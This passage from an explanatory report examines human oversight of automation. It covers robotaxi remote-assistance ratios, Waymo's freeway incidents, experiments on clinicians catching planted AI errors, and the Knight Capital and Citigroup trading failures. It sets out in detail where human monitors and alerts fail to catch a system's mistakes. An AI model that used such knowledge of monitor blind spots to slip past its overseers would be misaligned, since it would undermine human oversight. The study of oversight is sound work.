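If each car runs alone for 58 minutes and then needs a 2-minute call, one worker can handle 60 / 2, or 30 cars. If the worker needs an extra minute per call to understand the situation, the number falls to about 20. If calls still take 2 minutes but engineers double the time between them, one worker can handle 59 cars, but the remaining calls will probably be the more unusual ones and may take longer.

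The formula assumes that calls arrive one after another with no gaps, but real calls overlap. If one worker has 30 cars that call at random, two or more will need help at the same moment about 26% of the time. With 10 cars per worker, this falls to about 4%. Sharing calls among a team also helps. One worker with 15 cars would face overlapping calls about 9% of the time, but if ten workers share 150 cars, more than ten cars will need help at once only about 1% of the time. These figures are optimistic, because a power cut or closed road can make dozens of cars call together.

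Company figures suggest operators plan for this. Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, disclosed in November 2023 that its cars received remote help 2% to 4% of the time. By the formula, one person could handle 25 to 50 cars. Cruise said it had about one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 cars, which leaves much spare capacity. Such ratios are hard to compare between companies because one may count only the staff who answer calls, while another may include those who help passengers or send tow trucks.

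Governments differ over whether to set a minimum ratio of remote supervisors to driverless vehicles. In guidelines from December 2023, China's Ministry of Transport required at least one remote safety officer for every three fully driverless taxis. Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving instead requires each vehicle to have a technical supervisor, who can switch it off remotely and approve manoeuvres that it proposes. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a licensed operator responsible for detecting and responding to problems when no one on board is in charge. The government planned to bring the Act fully into effect in the second half of 2027. California's 2018 rules for driverless testing required a communication link between the car and a remote operator, but did not set a minimum ratio.

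China's limit of three cars per worker is a tenth of the 30 in the example. At the same call rate, a worker with three cars would be busy for only 6 minutes an hour. The spare time helps if the worker's job is to answer calls quickly. If the job also includes noticing mistakes that the car doesn't report, the worker has to watch for long periods for rare events, which people do badly. Regulators who set a ratio should therefore also say which job the worker has.

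### Waymo's record without a driver

Waymo has the most evidence on how cars perform without a supervisor on board. By the company's count, its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a driver by June 2026. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports that they were in 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death.

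An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, supports the general picture. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* compared about 50 million driverless miles with 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same places. It found that the driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police and 81% fewer injury crashes per mile. Compared with human drivers, Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where there were few crashes to count. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) called the study some of the strongest evidence so far that driverless cars can be safer than human drivers.

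The comparison has limits. The cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, according to Quartz (2026). Deaths are too rare for precise estimates, since American drivers as a whole have a little over one fatal accident per 100 million miles. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so many of the miles were driven by versions no longer in use. The record also compares Waymo with ordinary drivers, so it does not show whether adding an attentive supervisor would make a Waymo safer. The evidence on Level 2 drivers gives little reason to expect a large improvement.

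Waymo's cars repeated a fault despite their good average record. On 5 November 2026, three of them entered an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California. In a separate incident in San Francisco, a Waymo tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions, but it stopped driverless freeway trips nationwide.

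It was the second such stop of the year. After similar incidents in May, Waymo had paused its freeway service, made corrections, and gradually resumed the service from late July. The department found that cars kept entering construction zones despite the corrections. Waymo continued to provide more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

Remote assistance may not help in cases like these, because a car calls for help only when it detects a problem. A car that misidentifies a closed lane as open may drive on without calling. The formula counts only the calls cars make, so a company could have enough staff to answer every call immediately and still miss these errors.

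### Where vehicles still need people

To deal with repeated faults like the one that led to the freeway ban, a company needs its own supervisors who can see the whole fleet. They need the authority to withdraw its cars from a type of road before a regulator does. The company also needs remote workers to help cars that are stuck, and staff on the ground for cars that cannot move.

Prototypes and newly changed software still need someone at the wheel. After the bar, Waymo kept testing on freeways with specialists in the driver's seat. They have much the same job as the operator in Tempe, but better software will give them fewer failures to keep them alert. Uber's experience supports putting a second person in the car, leaving automatic braking on and regularly reviewing recordings of the operators.

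Level 2 cars are the hardest case, because their safety depends on millions of drivers whom no employer trains or observes. Victor and colleagues recommend that designers either build automation that does not rely on the driver or make it unmistakable that the driver is in charge. De Winter, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, has explored a way to keep the driver in charge. The person drives, and the computer takes control only when a camera detects that the person is distracted. The car does not tell drivers that it is acting as a backup, so that they will not come to rely on it. De Winter tested versions of this idea with 91 people in a simulator, which is far from enough to show that it would prevent crashes on real roads.

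Passengers in some new vehicles cannot take over the driving, even if the vehicle enters a closed lane. On 3 September 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin with a small number of Cybercabs, which have no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals. The same day, NHTSA opened an inquiry (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026) into how Tesla had certified that the vehicles meet federal safety standards, including whether it had treated some standards as not applicable.

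## Do clinicians catch wrong AI advice and wrong treatment plans?

In experiments, clinicians catch most AI errors of some kinds and hardly any of others, and they also reject a good deal of correct advice. They should be able to catch more of a system's errors than drivers who supervise a car, because they have more time and most medical AI needs someone's approval before it acts. A driver may have two seconds to correct the car, whereas a physicist reviewing a radiotherapy plan has minutes and can ask a colleague.

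### How software drafts a radiotherapy plan

Radiotherapy planning begins with a CT scan. On each slice, someone outlines the tissue to treat and the healthy organs nearby. Planners then add a margin of several millimetres around the target, because organs move and the patient's position varies slightly between sessions. An oncologist prescribes the dose, and an optimisation program searches for beam shapes and strengths that deliver that dose to the target while keeping each organ below its dose limit.

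AI now does much of the outlining. In *Contouring in transition*, a 2025 survey of 163 radiation oncologists and medical physicists in German-speaking countries, about two-thirds reported using it routinely. The Radiation Planning Assistant, which researchers at MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston are developing for clinics in low- and middle-income countries, also produces the treatment plan. Staff upload the scan and enter the dose, the areas to treat and the margins. If someone enters the wrong margin, the software can produce a plan that meets every dose goal for the wrong volume.

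The oncologist approves the outlines and the plan, the physicist checks the plan against the prescription, and the therapists who run the machine check again before treatment. *Development and validation of a checklist* (Nealon, Court and colleagues, 2022) cites an analysis in which the physicists' review alone caught 63% of errors and all the checks together caught 97%. But the extra checks add little if everyone works from the same outdated scan, as with plan 2,001.

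### Which errors physicists catch

In *Utilizing simulated errors in radiotherapy plans* (2018), Gopan, Smith and colleagues planted 17 serious errors in six mock treatment charts and asked eight physicists to review them. The physicists caught 67%. They almost always noticed when the planned dose differed from the prescription, which they could find by comparing two numbers. Nobody noticed when a plan was built on the wrong CT scan, much the same fault as in plan 2,001. Few reviews tested this error, so the true detection rate could be as high as 39%, which would still leave most such plans uncorrected.

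Physicists caught a smaller share of real errors. *The effectiveness of pretreatment physics plan review for detecting errors* (Gopan, Zeng and colleagues, 2016) examined three years of incident reports at one institution. Physicists caught 47 (38%) of the 125 potentially serious errors that reached their review and could have been caught there. The true share may be lower, because incident reports include only errors that someone eventually noticed. The real errors also differed from the planted ones, so the gap between 38% and 67% does not measure how much more careful people are in a test.

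Both studies predate the spread of automated planning. Nealon and colleagues tested how well physicists catch errors in plans from the Radiation Planning Assistant. Eight physicists each reviewed ten plans, five of which contained a planted error, and caught 68% of the errors. Two weeks later they reviewed ten more with a 90-item checklist and caught 88%. In a second experiment with 14 trainee physicists, those without a checklist caught 53% of the errors and those with a shortened version caught 70%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

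The table shows how detection varied with the kind of error. The figure for wrong prescriptions comes from *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors* (Court, Douglas and colleagues, 2026).

| Error | Reviewers | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Beams centred on the wrong point, visible in a reference image | Physicists, mock charts (Gopan and colleagues, 2018) | 93% |
| Planned dose differs from the prescription | Physicists, mock charts (Gopan and colleagues, 2018) | 92% |
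| Wrong prescription entered | Physicists, automated plans (Court and colleagues) | 80% |
| Target not covered as prescribed | Physicists, automated plans (Nealon and colleagues, 2022) | 50%, or 100% with a checklist |
| Beams centred on the wrong point in the planning system | Physicists, mock charts (Gopan and colleagues, 2018) | 38% |
| Whole plan scaled to too high or too low a dose | Physicists, automated plans (Nealon and colleagues, 2022) | 25%, or 75% with a checklist |
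| Target not covered as prescribed | Trainees, automated plans (Nealon and colleagues, 2022) | 0%, or 17% with a checklist |
| Plan built on the wrong CT scan | Physicists, mock charts (Gopan and colleagues, 2018) | 0% |

Physicists were far better at noticing a wrong centre point in a reference image than in the planning system, so an error's location may affect whether reviewers catch it as much as its severity does. Practice could explain part of the improvement with the checklist, because all eight physicists did the reviews without it first. The researchers also drew the checklist and the planted errors from the same analysis of likely failures, so the checklist may do little to help reviewers catch errors that nobody foresaw.

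A physicist can also catch every error and still be a poor reviewer. Court and colleagues gave five physicists 20 fully automated plans for prostate cancer. Four of the plans had a margin of 3 mm, although the clinic's protocol required 4 mm towards the back and 6 mm in other directions. The smaller margin lowered the median dose reaching at least 98% of the intended prostate volume from 59.0 to 56.2 gray (the unit of absorbed radiation), below the 57 gray the protocol required.

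Two of the physicists never commented on margins and missed all four errors. The other three found all four, but also objected to 37%, 69% and 87% of the plans with correct margins. Someone who objected to 87% of plans at random would have a 57% chance of flagging all four wrong ones, so that physicist may have had almost no ability to tell wrong margins from correct ones. At 37%, the chance would be only about 2%. In half of the plans, the name of the target region indicated whether the margin was standard, but this made no difference to the results. The physicists may not have expected to find that information in a name.

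Physicists in these tests knew they were checking for problems, but Nealon, Douglas and colleagues (2023), in *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools*, told reviewers only that they were testing how easy the software was to use. Five radiation therapists checked scans containing three planted errors, and four of them caught all three. The fifth described all the errors aloud but was distracted and approved the scans anyway. Physicists who checked outlines did much worse. After a software fault forced the researchers to restart that test, none of the physicists noticed that a target outline was missing ten slices. They said they were not used to being responsible for outlines, which suggests that adding a check to someone's workflow does not make them able to do it.

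### Correcting an outline that is already on the screen

Planted errors are usually clear mistakes, but software often gets an outline slightly wrong, and the reviewer has to decide how far to move it. Guberina, Khouya and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy*, studied this in bladder cancer treatment, where staff rescan the patient at each session and update the target outline. Thirteen physicians corrected outlines that three methods had produced for the same scans, without knowing which method had produced which.

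The researchers focused on places where two of the methods differed by more than 5 mm, and used nearby landmarks such as bone to determine the correct position. In 151 of 169 comparisons, the outline that began further from the correct position was still further away after the same physician corrected both. On average, about 70% of the original error remained. The most effective physician left 43% of it, and the least effective removed none. Physicians with more than two years of outlining experience did somewhat better.

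These were real errors by usable software, which makes the result more convincing than one from invented mistakes. Because the researchers chose the places where the methods disagreed most, the 70% may not apply to a whole outline. The physicians' answers depended heavily on the outline they started from, but nobody drew the targets from scratch, so the experiment does not show whether physicians would have been more accurate without the software.

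In *Clinical validation of AI-assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning* (Arjmandi, Sebzari and colleagues, 2025), two oncologists outlined the prostates and nearby organs of 15 patients by hand, then corrected AI outlines of the same patients two months later. The overlap between the two oncologists' prostate outlines rose from 0.78 to 0.89, where 1 is a perfect match. Yet for the prostate and rectum, the corrected outlines were generally no closer to an expert panel's reference than the hand-drawn ones. Reviewers who start from the same outline can agree because they have kept the same errors, so their agreement doesn't prove that the outlines are accurate.

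A fall in corrections is also hard to interpret. *Auditing the clinical usage of deep-learning based organ-at-risk auto-segmentation* (Mason, Doherty and colleagues, 2025) covered 1,255 patients and found that staff edited AI outlines of organs less after an initial period. They may have become complacent, or they may have learned which small edits don't affect treatment.

### Dangerous advice in a simulated intensive care unit

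Clinicians do much better when the advice is plainly dangerous. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) studied 38 intensive-care physicians in a simulated ward in London, with a mannequin as the patient, a working monitor, paper charts and a researcher playing the nurse. Each physician saw six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For each patient, they chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, saw the doses that an AI system had supposedly recommended, and chose again. They also said whether they would stop a machine that was about to give the recommended doses.

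The advice was safe for four of the six patients and an extreme overdose or underdose for the other two. Physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The paper's abstract gives 92% instead of 83% because it also counts unsafe recommendations on which physicians asked for a second opinion, assuming that a senior colleague would have stopped the treatment. The 29% does not include such requests, so 83% is the fairer figure to compare with it.

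In one of the unsafe cases, the nurse then tried up to three times, following a script, to change the physician's mind. Only two of the 38 physicians, both junior, switched from stopping the unsafe treatment to accepting it. Junior physicians stopped unsafe advice slightly less often than senior ones, but they made up for this by asking for a second opinion much more often (70% against 28%).

The researchers tracked the eye movements of 19 of the physicians. Unsafe advice made them look more at the AI's screen, but not more at the patient's chart or monitor. They probably didn't need to, because they had already examined the patient and chosen a dose, and the AI's dose was far from theirs. This is good evidence that intensive-care physicians reject extreme doses when they have time to think. It is weak evidence of how they would handle a dose that is wrong by a third, or a night shift with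 several patients deteriorating at once.

### An AI system that stops working

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether people notice when a good system breaks down. Their 48 participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with recommendations from an AI system. The researchers call the participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were residents and 11 were experienced doctors. All of them read beforehand that the system had been 96% accurate in validation.

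The recordings came in four blocks of ten. The researchers edited the recommendations so that 90% were correct in the first block, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and none in the fourth. In the last block, they also paired each sound with the image of a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong.

With the AI's advice, participants were right 81% of the time in the first block and 58% in the last. Half of the sounds were abnormal, so guessing would have given 50%. In the last block the AI was always wrong and there were only two possible answers, so participants' answers matched the AI's whenever they were wrong, in about 42% of cases.

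Few participants realised that the system had become less reliable. After the experiment, 6 of the 48 (12.5%) mentioned the decline without prompting, and 18 (37.5%) reported it when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system. Average trust fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale.

In a form of cognitive forcing, half of the participants had to classify each sound before they saw the AI's recommendation, and could then revise their answer. Schlicker and colleagues expected this to help, but it did not improve accuracy overall. In the last block, these participants were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. With 24 people in each group, this is weak evidence that cognitive forcing lowers accuracy. It is better evidence that forming an independent opinion is not enough, because these participants' first answers were more accurate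 than their final ones.

Falling confidence may explain why they gave up good answers. Over the four blocks, they became less confident in their first answers, although the accuracy of those answers did not decline significantly. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy led people who disagreed with the AI to doubt themselves instead of the system. The physicians in the sepsis simulation had also chosen a dose before they saw the AI's, but they could be sure that an extreme dose was dangerous, while it is harder to be sure about a faint heart murmur.

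Schlicker and colleagues point out several limits. Participants heard isolated recordings, with no patient to examine and almost no other clinical information. The AI's accuracy fell quickly and always in the same order, so the researchers cannot rule out order effects or separate the effect of wrong advice in the last block from that of the mismatched images. A real malfunction could be subtler or come and go, and a busy doctor might be less likely to notice it. Participants also had little evidence of a decline at first, because the second block contained only three more wrong recommendations than the first.

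The researchers propose two tests of successful oversight. People working with AI should either do better than the AI alone or do no worse than people alone. In the first block, participants were less accurate than the AI, so they failed the first test. In the other three blocks, they beat the AI but did worse than people without it. Requiring only one of the tests is therefore a low bar. In the last block, participants passed the first test only because the AI was always wrong, even though it had made their diagnoses worse. A hospital assessing whether supervision is worthwhile should apply both tests.

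### Experience and contrary evidence

Experience helps clinicians resist wrong advice, but how much it helps varies. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each image came with a category on the standard scale of suspicion for cancer, and the radiologists believed an AI system had suggested it. The suggestion was wrong for 12 of the mammograms.

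| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

All three groups did about equally well when the AI's suggestions were correct, so a manager who looked only at those cases would have seen no benefit from experience. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced radiologists were about twice as accurate as the others but still wrong more than half the time. If the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions were harder to read, part of the drop in accuracy would have occurred without the AI.

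More recent results from residents are more encouraging. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents 15 written breast-imaging cases, each with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer. Residents in their first three years chose the right next step in 77% of cases when the estimate was right and 45% when it was wrong. Residents in their last two years did so in 91% and 89% of cases. But the wrong estimates were off by at least 33 percentage points, and the residents read descriptions of the images instead of the images. When an estimate is wrong, it is probably easier to trust a clear description that contradicts it than one's own reading of an unclear image.

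Clinicians might also learn to distrust a system by seeing how patients fare. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, using two online experiments with 223 physicians. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had labelled half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

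The labels did not predict how well the drug worked. In the first experiment, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, whatever their label. Physicians nevertheless treated 89% of the patients labelled "highly sensitive" and 56% of the others. They later rated the drug's effectiveness, on a scale from 0 to 100, at 70 for the first group and 51 for the second. The correct answer was 50 for both. In real care, physicians who trusted such a wrong label would withhold a useful drug from many patients.

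In the second experiment, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. Physicians still treated 78% of patients in one group and 37% in the other, and rated the drug's effectiveness at 68 and 47, respectively. The correct rating was 0. The higher rating is close to the recovery rate, so some physicians may have counted recoveries among treated patients without considering how many would have recovered anyway.

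Each physician had only weak evidence against the labels. A typical physician in the first experiment treated about 27 patients in one group and 17 in the other. With samples this small, the groups' recovery rates would often differ by 14 percentage points by chance, so one physician could not be sure that the groups were the same. Following the label at first was also reasonable, since nobody had said that the AI was untested. But chance differences would favour each group equally often, so they cannot explain why physicians on average rated the drug higher for patients with the favourable label, and they explain even less of the physicians' belief in a useless drug. Vinas and colleagues caution that doctors normally know far more about their patients, and that those with research training might test a label more actively.

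### What planted errors can and cannot show

In these experiments, the AI was wrong far more often than a good system would be. Half of the plans in the checklist study and a quarter of the prostate plans contained an error. A third of the advice in the sepsis simulation was unsafe, and half of the heart-sound recommendations were wrong. Researchers have little choice, because observing 100 errors at a rate of one in 1,000 would take 100,000 reviews, or more than 8,000 hours at five minutes each.

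A detection rate from such a test is probably too high for ordinary work, because people become more reluctant to object when errors are rare. If physicians stopped 83% of unsafe advice and 29% of safe advice, as in the sepsis results, but only one recommendation in 1,000 was unsafe, they would stop about 350 safe recommendations for every unsafe one. Hospitals would be unlikely to tolerate that for long. Under the bell-curve model used earlier for signal detection, if physicians objected so rarely that they stopped only 1% of safe advice, they would stop only about 21% of unsafe advice, even if they could still tell the two apart equally well.

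This calculation is rough, because extreme doses may be easier to notice than in the model. Features of real clinics, such as higher stakes than in experiments and colleagues who know the patient, could also help staff catch errors. A hospital should therefore not use 83% in its safety case as the share of errors its staff will catch.

Planted errors are more informative when people miss them than when they catch them. If physicists overlook a wrong scan in a test full of errors, they are unlikely to notice it after 2,000 correct plans. The same applies to the heart-sound experiment, where most participants did not notice the AI's decline even though it ended up wrong every time, which should have made the decline easier to notice. Tests with many errors are also useful for comparing two displays or two groups of reviewers, although an advantage found this way may shrink when errors are rare.

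### Rejected advice and better care

Clinicians sometimes reject correct AI advice. In the first block of the heart-sound experiment, the AI was right 90% of the time and participants were right 81% of the time, so they must have rejected between 10% and 21% of its correct recommendations, depending on whether they caught none or all of its errors. Rejecting safe advice about sepsis doesn't necessarily harm the patient, because doctors disagree about the best dose and may replace one acceptable dose with another, but a wrong answer about a heart murmur is harder to excuse.

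Sánchez describes a larger gap in a randomised trial of diagnosis from written cases. GPT-4, an earlier language model, scored 92% alone. Physicians scored 76% with access to it and 74% without, a difference that could be due to chance. Rejected advice may not explain the whole gap between the physicians and the model, because physicians may have asked it less useful questions than the researchers did. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, wrong advice from a model misled even physicians who had training in AI.

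Clinicians can therefore trust the same kind of system both too much and too little. A general warning to be more sceptical could prevent some commission errors but would probably cause more false overrides. Clinicians need a way to tell which advice is wrong, and in most of these experiments they had little evidence beyond their own reading of the case.

Trials in ordinary care measure the overall effect better, because errors and diseases occur at their natural rates. The largest that Sánchez reviews is MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening with about 106,000 women. Radiologists working with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. Their reading workload fell by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screenings, which include those that screening had missed, were no more common with AI (1.55 per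 1,000 women against 1.76). The share of healthy women correctly cleared was the same in both groups.

AI also helped doctors find growths during colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. In a trial with 685 patients, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 40% of patients without AI and 55% with it. In another trial, with 1,058 patients, the figures were 20% and 29%. A separate study suggests that doctors who routinely use such tools may become worse at finding adenomas without them. None of these trials has shown that AI reduces deaths.

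These results are consistent with the experiments on wrong advice, because the trials compared whole ways of working and did not measure how many of the AI's errors doctors caught. Patients can be better off even if doctors miss most of those errors, as long as the AI prevents more mistakes than it causes. Doctors can also immediately check each spot that software marks, while a radiotherapy plan depends on dozens of choices that may not be visible on the screen.

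For some narrow tasks, developers have removed the specialist. Sánchez describes a trial of 900 people with diabetes in which an AI system screened for diabetic eye disease without a specialist reviewing its results. It detected 87% of cases and correctly cleared 91% of people without the disease, which met the targets set in advance for US regulators. The trial did not test whether a specialist checking each result would have corrected more mistakes than they introduced.

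## What can a person supervise in automated trading?

A trading system can send hundreds of orders before a person has read one, whereas a physicist has minutes to review a treatment plan. In May 2021, a fault in Citigroup's London systems sent repeated orders for a single share at about 600 a second. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, reports a total of 1,066,493 orders. A person approving one order a second would have needed more than 12 days without a break.

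A trader can still approve the instruction that starts the process. To sell a million shares, for example, the trader enters one large "parent" order, and software splits it into many small "child" orders and times each one. Nobody can approve the child orders one by one. People set limits in advance that the software cannot exceed, watch totals and alarms while it trades, and stop it if something looks wrong.

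### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, the US broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a fault that ran for about 45 minutes. In its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), the US market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), traced the loss to old code in the program that split customers' orders and sent them to exchanges. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

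Knight had stopped using this code, called Power Peg, in 2003 but left it on its servers. The code originally counted the shares traded and stopped once an order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. The code would now send orders indefinitely if anything activated it.

In late July 2012, a technician installed new software to replace the old code but missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written rule requiring a check. The new software reused an order marker that had once activated Power Peg. On seven servers, the marker started the new program, but on the eighth it still started Power Peg.

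From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent 97 emails to a group of staff, naming the error "Power Peg disabled". They had almost an hour and a half to act before trading began at 9:30, and nobody did. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts and staff did not usually read them, so the failure was more a flaw in how Knight had set up the monitoring than a lapse of attention.

After the market opened, the faulty code turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders and produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Senior staff saw at the opening that a large position was building up in an internal account, but the account held positions from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where this one came from. Their monitoring screen did not show the account's limit, produced no automatic alerts and lagged when trading was heavy.

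Knight had no procedure that told staff when to disconnect a faulty system, so its engineers looked for the cause while the orders continued. While trying to fix the problem, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked. This made the problem worse, because new orders then activated the old code on those servers too. The staff had detected the problem but misjudged its cause, which they didn't need to know to disconnect the system.

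Knight's $460 million loss, spread over 45 minutes, averages about $10 million a minute, or $170,000 a second. The final loss depended on the prices Knight got when it closed its positions, so this average is only a rough guide to what noticing late costs. Knight's unwanted positions, counting both shares it had bought and shares it had sold without owning them, grew by nearly $150 million a minute. The internal account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. If all the positions had gone through that account at the average pace, they would have reached the limit in less than a second.

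Knight had received a smaller warning in October 2011, when a trading desk accidentally used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that fault but did not examine more broadly whether its systems could send wrong orders. Knight later paid a $12 million penalty. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the market access rule, which governs brokers' controls over the orders they send.

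### The Citigroup error

On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London who wanted to sell $58 million of shares entered 58 million as the number of units of a share index instead of as the dollar value. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so this created a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion. Because a person made the first error, the case is weak evidence about how well people catch an algorithm's mistakes, but it is good evidence about warnings that have become routine.

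The trader did check the value before going further, but the check failed. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, a price feed was unavailable, so the software multiplied the number of units by −1 instead of by the price. It displayed −58,000,000, which looked like the figure the trader expected. Other boxes on the same screen showed the correct total, but the trader looked only at this one.

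A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, which filled 40 screens. The trader pressed "Override soft warnings" without scrolling. One of the soft warnings, at the bottom of the list, concerned the total value of the basket, but it gave no figure because market data were missing.

Citigroup had evidence that traders saw such pop-ups as routine. In November 2020, a trader on the same desk closed one and sent an order with the wrong price limits. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, the trader indicated that the pop-up appeared frequently because of problems with market data and price limits. Two internal reviews that year found that managers in the share-trading business did not monitor how traders overrode soft blocks. These conditions are likely to cause alert fatigue, in which people see so many unimportant warnings that they stop paying attention to them. The regulators did not establish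 that alert fatigue explains the trader's actions in the 2022 incident.

A long list of warnings cannot be the whole explanation. After the override, a second window appeared for final confirmation. It correctly showed the total value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times what the trader had intended, and the trader clicked "OK". A shorter, clearer pop-up might have helped, but the trader's response to the second window suggests that it would not have been a reliable safeguard.

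Automatic controls stopped most of the basket, as the FCA's figures show.

| What happened to the orders | Number | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, cancelled them | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading algorithm did not accept them, because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Controls suspended them after they had begun to trade | 242 | $163 billion |
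| They stayed active until the trader cancelled them | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The last group was still worth more than 400 times the intended sale. Because the algorithm was spreading the orders over the day, Citigroup sold only $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the rest. An index of European shares fell just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

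A hard block on the total value of a basket would have stopped every order. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, set at $4 billion by 2022, but London had none. London's hard block on single orders was set at $2 billion, too high to stop most of the orders. Another control suspended trading in a share if its price moved by more than a set percentage. Staff had raised the threshold from 5% to 15% at the start of the Covid pandemic and had not reviewed it since. Within two weeks of the error, Citigroup added the basket limit and tightened the other two controls.

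The human monitors did no better than the pop-up. In six seconds, the trading system produced 284 alerts about unusually large orders. The team that normally watched for them was on leave, and the colleagues covering for it did not pass the alerts on. Their own firm was selling at the time, but they called other trading desks and checked the news to find out why the market was falling. A second team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team did not send an email until 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the basket, and it followed up four hours later.

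The trader was the first to notice the error, about ten minutes after selling began, on a separate screen that showed the desk's overall exposure. It should have shown a position of about $1.1 billion that would gain if shares rose, but it showed a growing position of $800 million that would gain if they fell. Hundreds of alerts had not revealed the error, but the trader could see it by comparing a single total with an expected figure. Finding the cause and cancelling the orders took another three and a half minutes and several attempts.

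### Controls before, during and after an order

The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, requires brokers to have controls that block erroneous orders and orders above preset credit or capital limits. A broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply. The European Commission's technical standard, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), is more detailed, and Britain kept a version of it after leaving the EU. In February 2026, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's market regulators, added guidance on how to apply the EU standard. This guidance, the *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), is not binding.

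Supervision starts before an algorithm trades. Under the EU standard, a person chosen by senior management must authorise each new algorithm or substantial update. The firm must limit the algorithm's orders and positions, how many securities it can trade, and on how many exchanges. The firm also needs enough staff who understand its algorithms, and its risk and compliance staff need the authority to challenge traders. The SEC concluded that a written procedure for double-checking the installation could have prevented the episode at Knight.

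In the next layer, the software automatically checks each order against limits on price, value and size before sending it. The EU standard also limits how many messages a firm can send, and it requires a control that switches off a strategy after a set number of repeated trades until a designated person switches it back on.

Limits on single orders would not have stopped Knight's router, because each child order looked ordinary but the router sent far too many of them. ESMA therefore expects firms to check the parent order, each child order and the running total of the child orders, so that the total cannot exceed what the trader asked for. Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving its router with those that entered it.

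ESMA also says that a limit does not count as a hard block if the trader or the trading desk can override it, and that changing a hard block should involve the risk and compliance staff. ESMA strongly recommends soft blocks but does not require them, and it suggests that overriding one should take some effort, such as entering the order details again. This would work only if the trader had to enter the right detail. Re-entering the order at Citigroup would not have exposed the error if the trader had typed 58 million into the same wrong box. The check probably would have exposed it if the trader had been asked for the intended dollar value and the software had compared that with the order.

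ESMA says firms should also count how often each control is triggered. These counts help firms find alerts that have become routine. If traders override a soft block every day and the orders are fine, the firm can adjust the threshold or remove the block. If it sometimes catches a disastrous order, the firm can make the upper part of the block's range a hard block.

Limits on total exposure and losses guard against mistakes that look harmless in each individual order. A loss limit triggers only after the firm has lost money, so an exposure limit can trigger sooner. Knight had automatic shutdowns tied to profit and loss, but only for certain strategies in one of its trading groups.

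Under the EU standard, alerts must reach staff within five seconds, and both the trader and an independent risk team must monitor trading as it happens. ESMA does not consider the head of the trading desk independent, and says an IT department lacks the power to challenge a trader. At Knight's average rate, five seconds would have meant about 7,000 trades and a loss of $850,000. If a person had then taken two minutes to respond, the loss would have grown by another $20 million. Alerts are therefore useful mainly when automatic limits have already slowed the damage.

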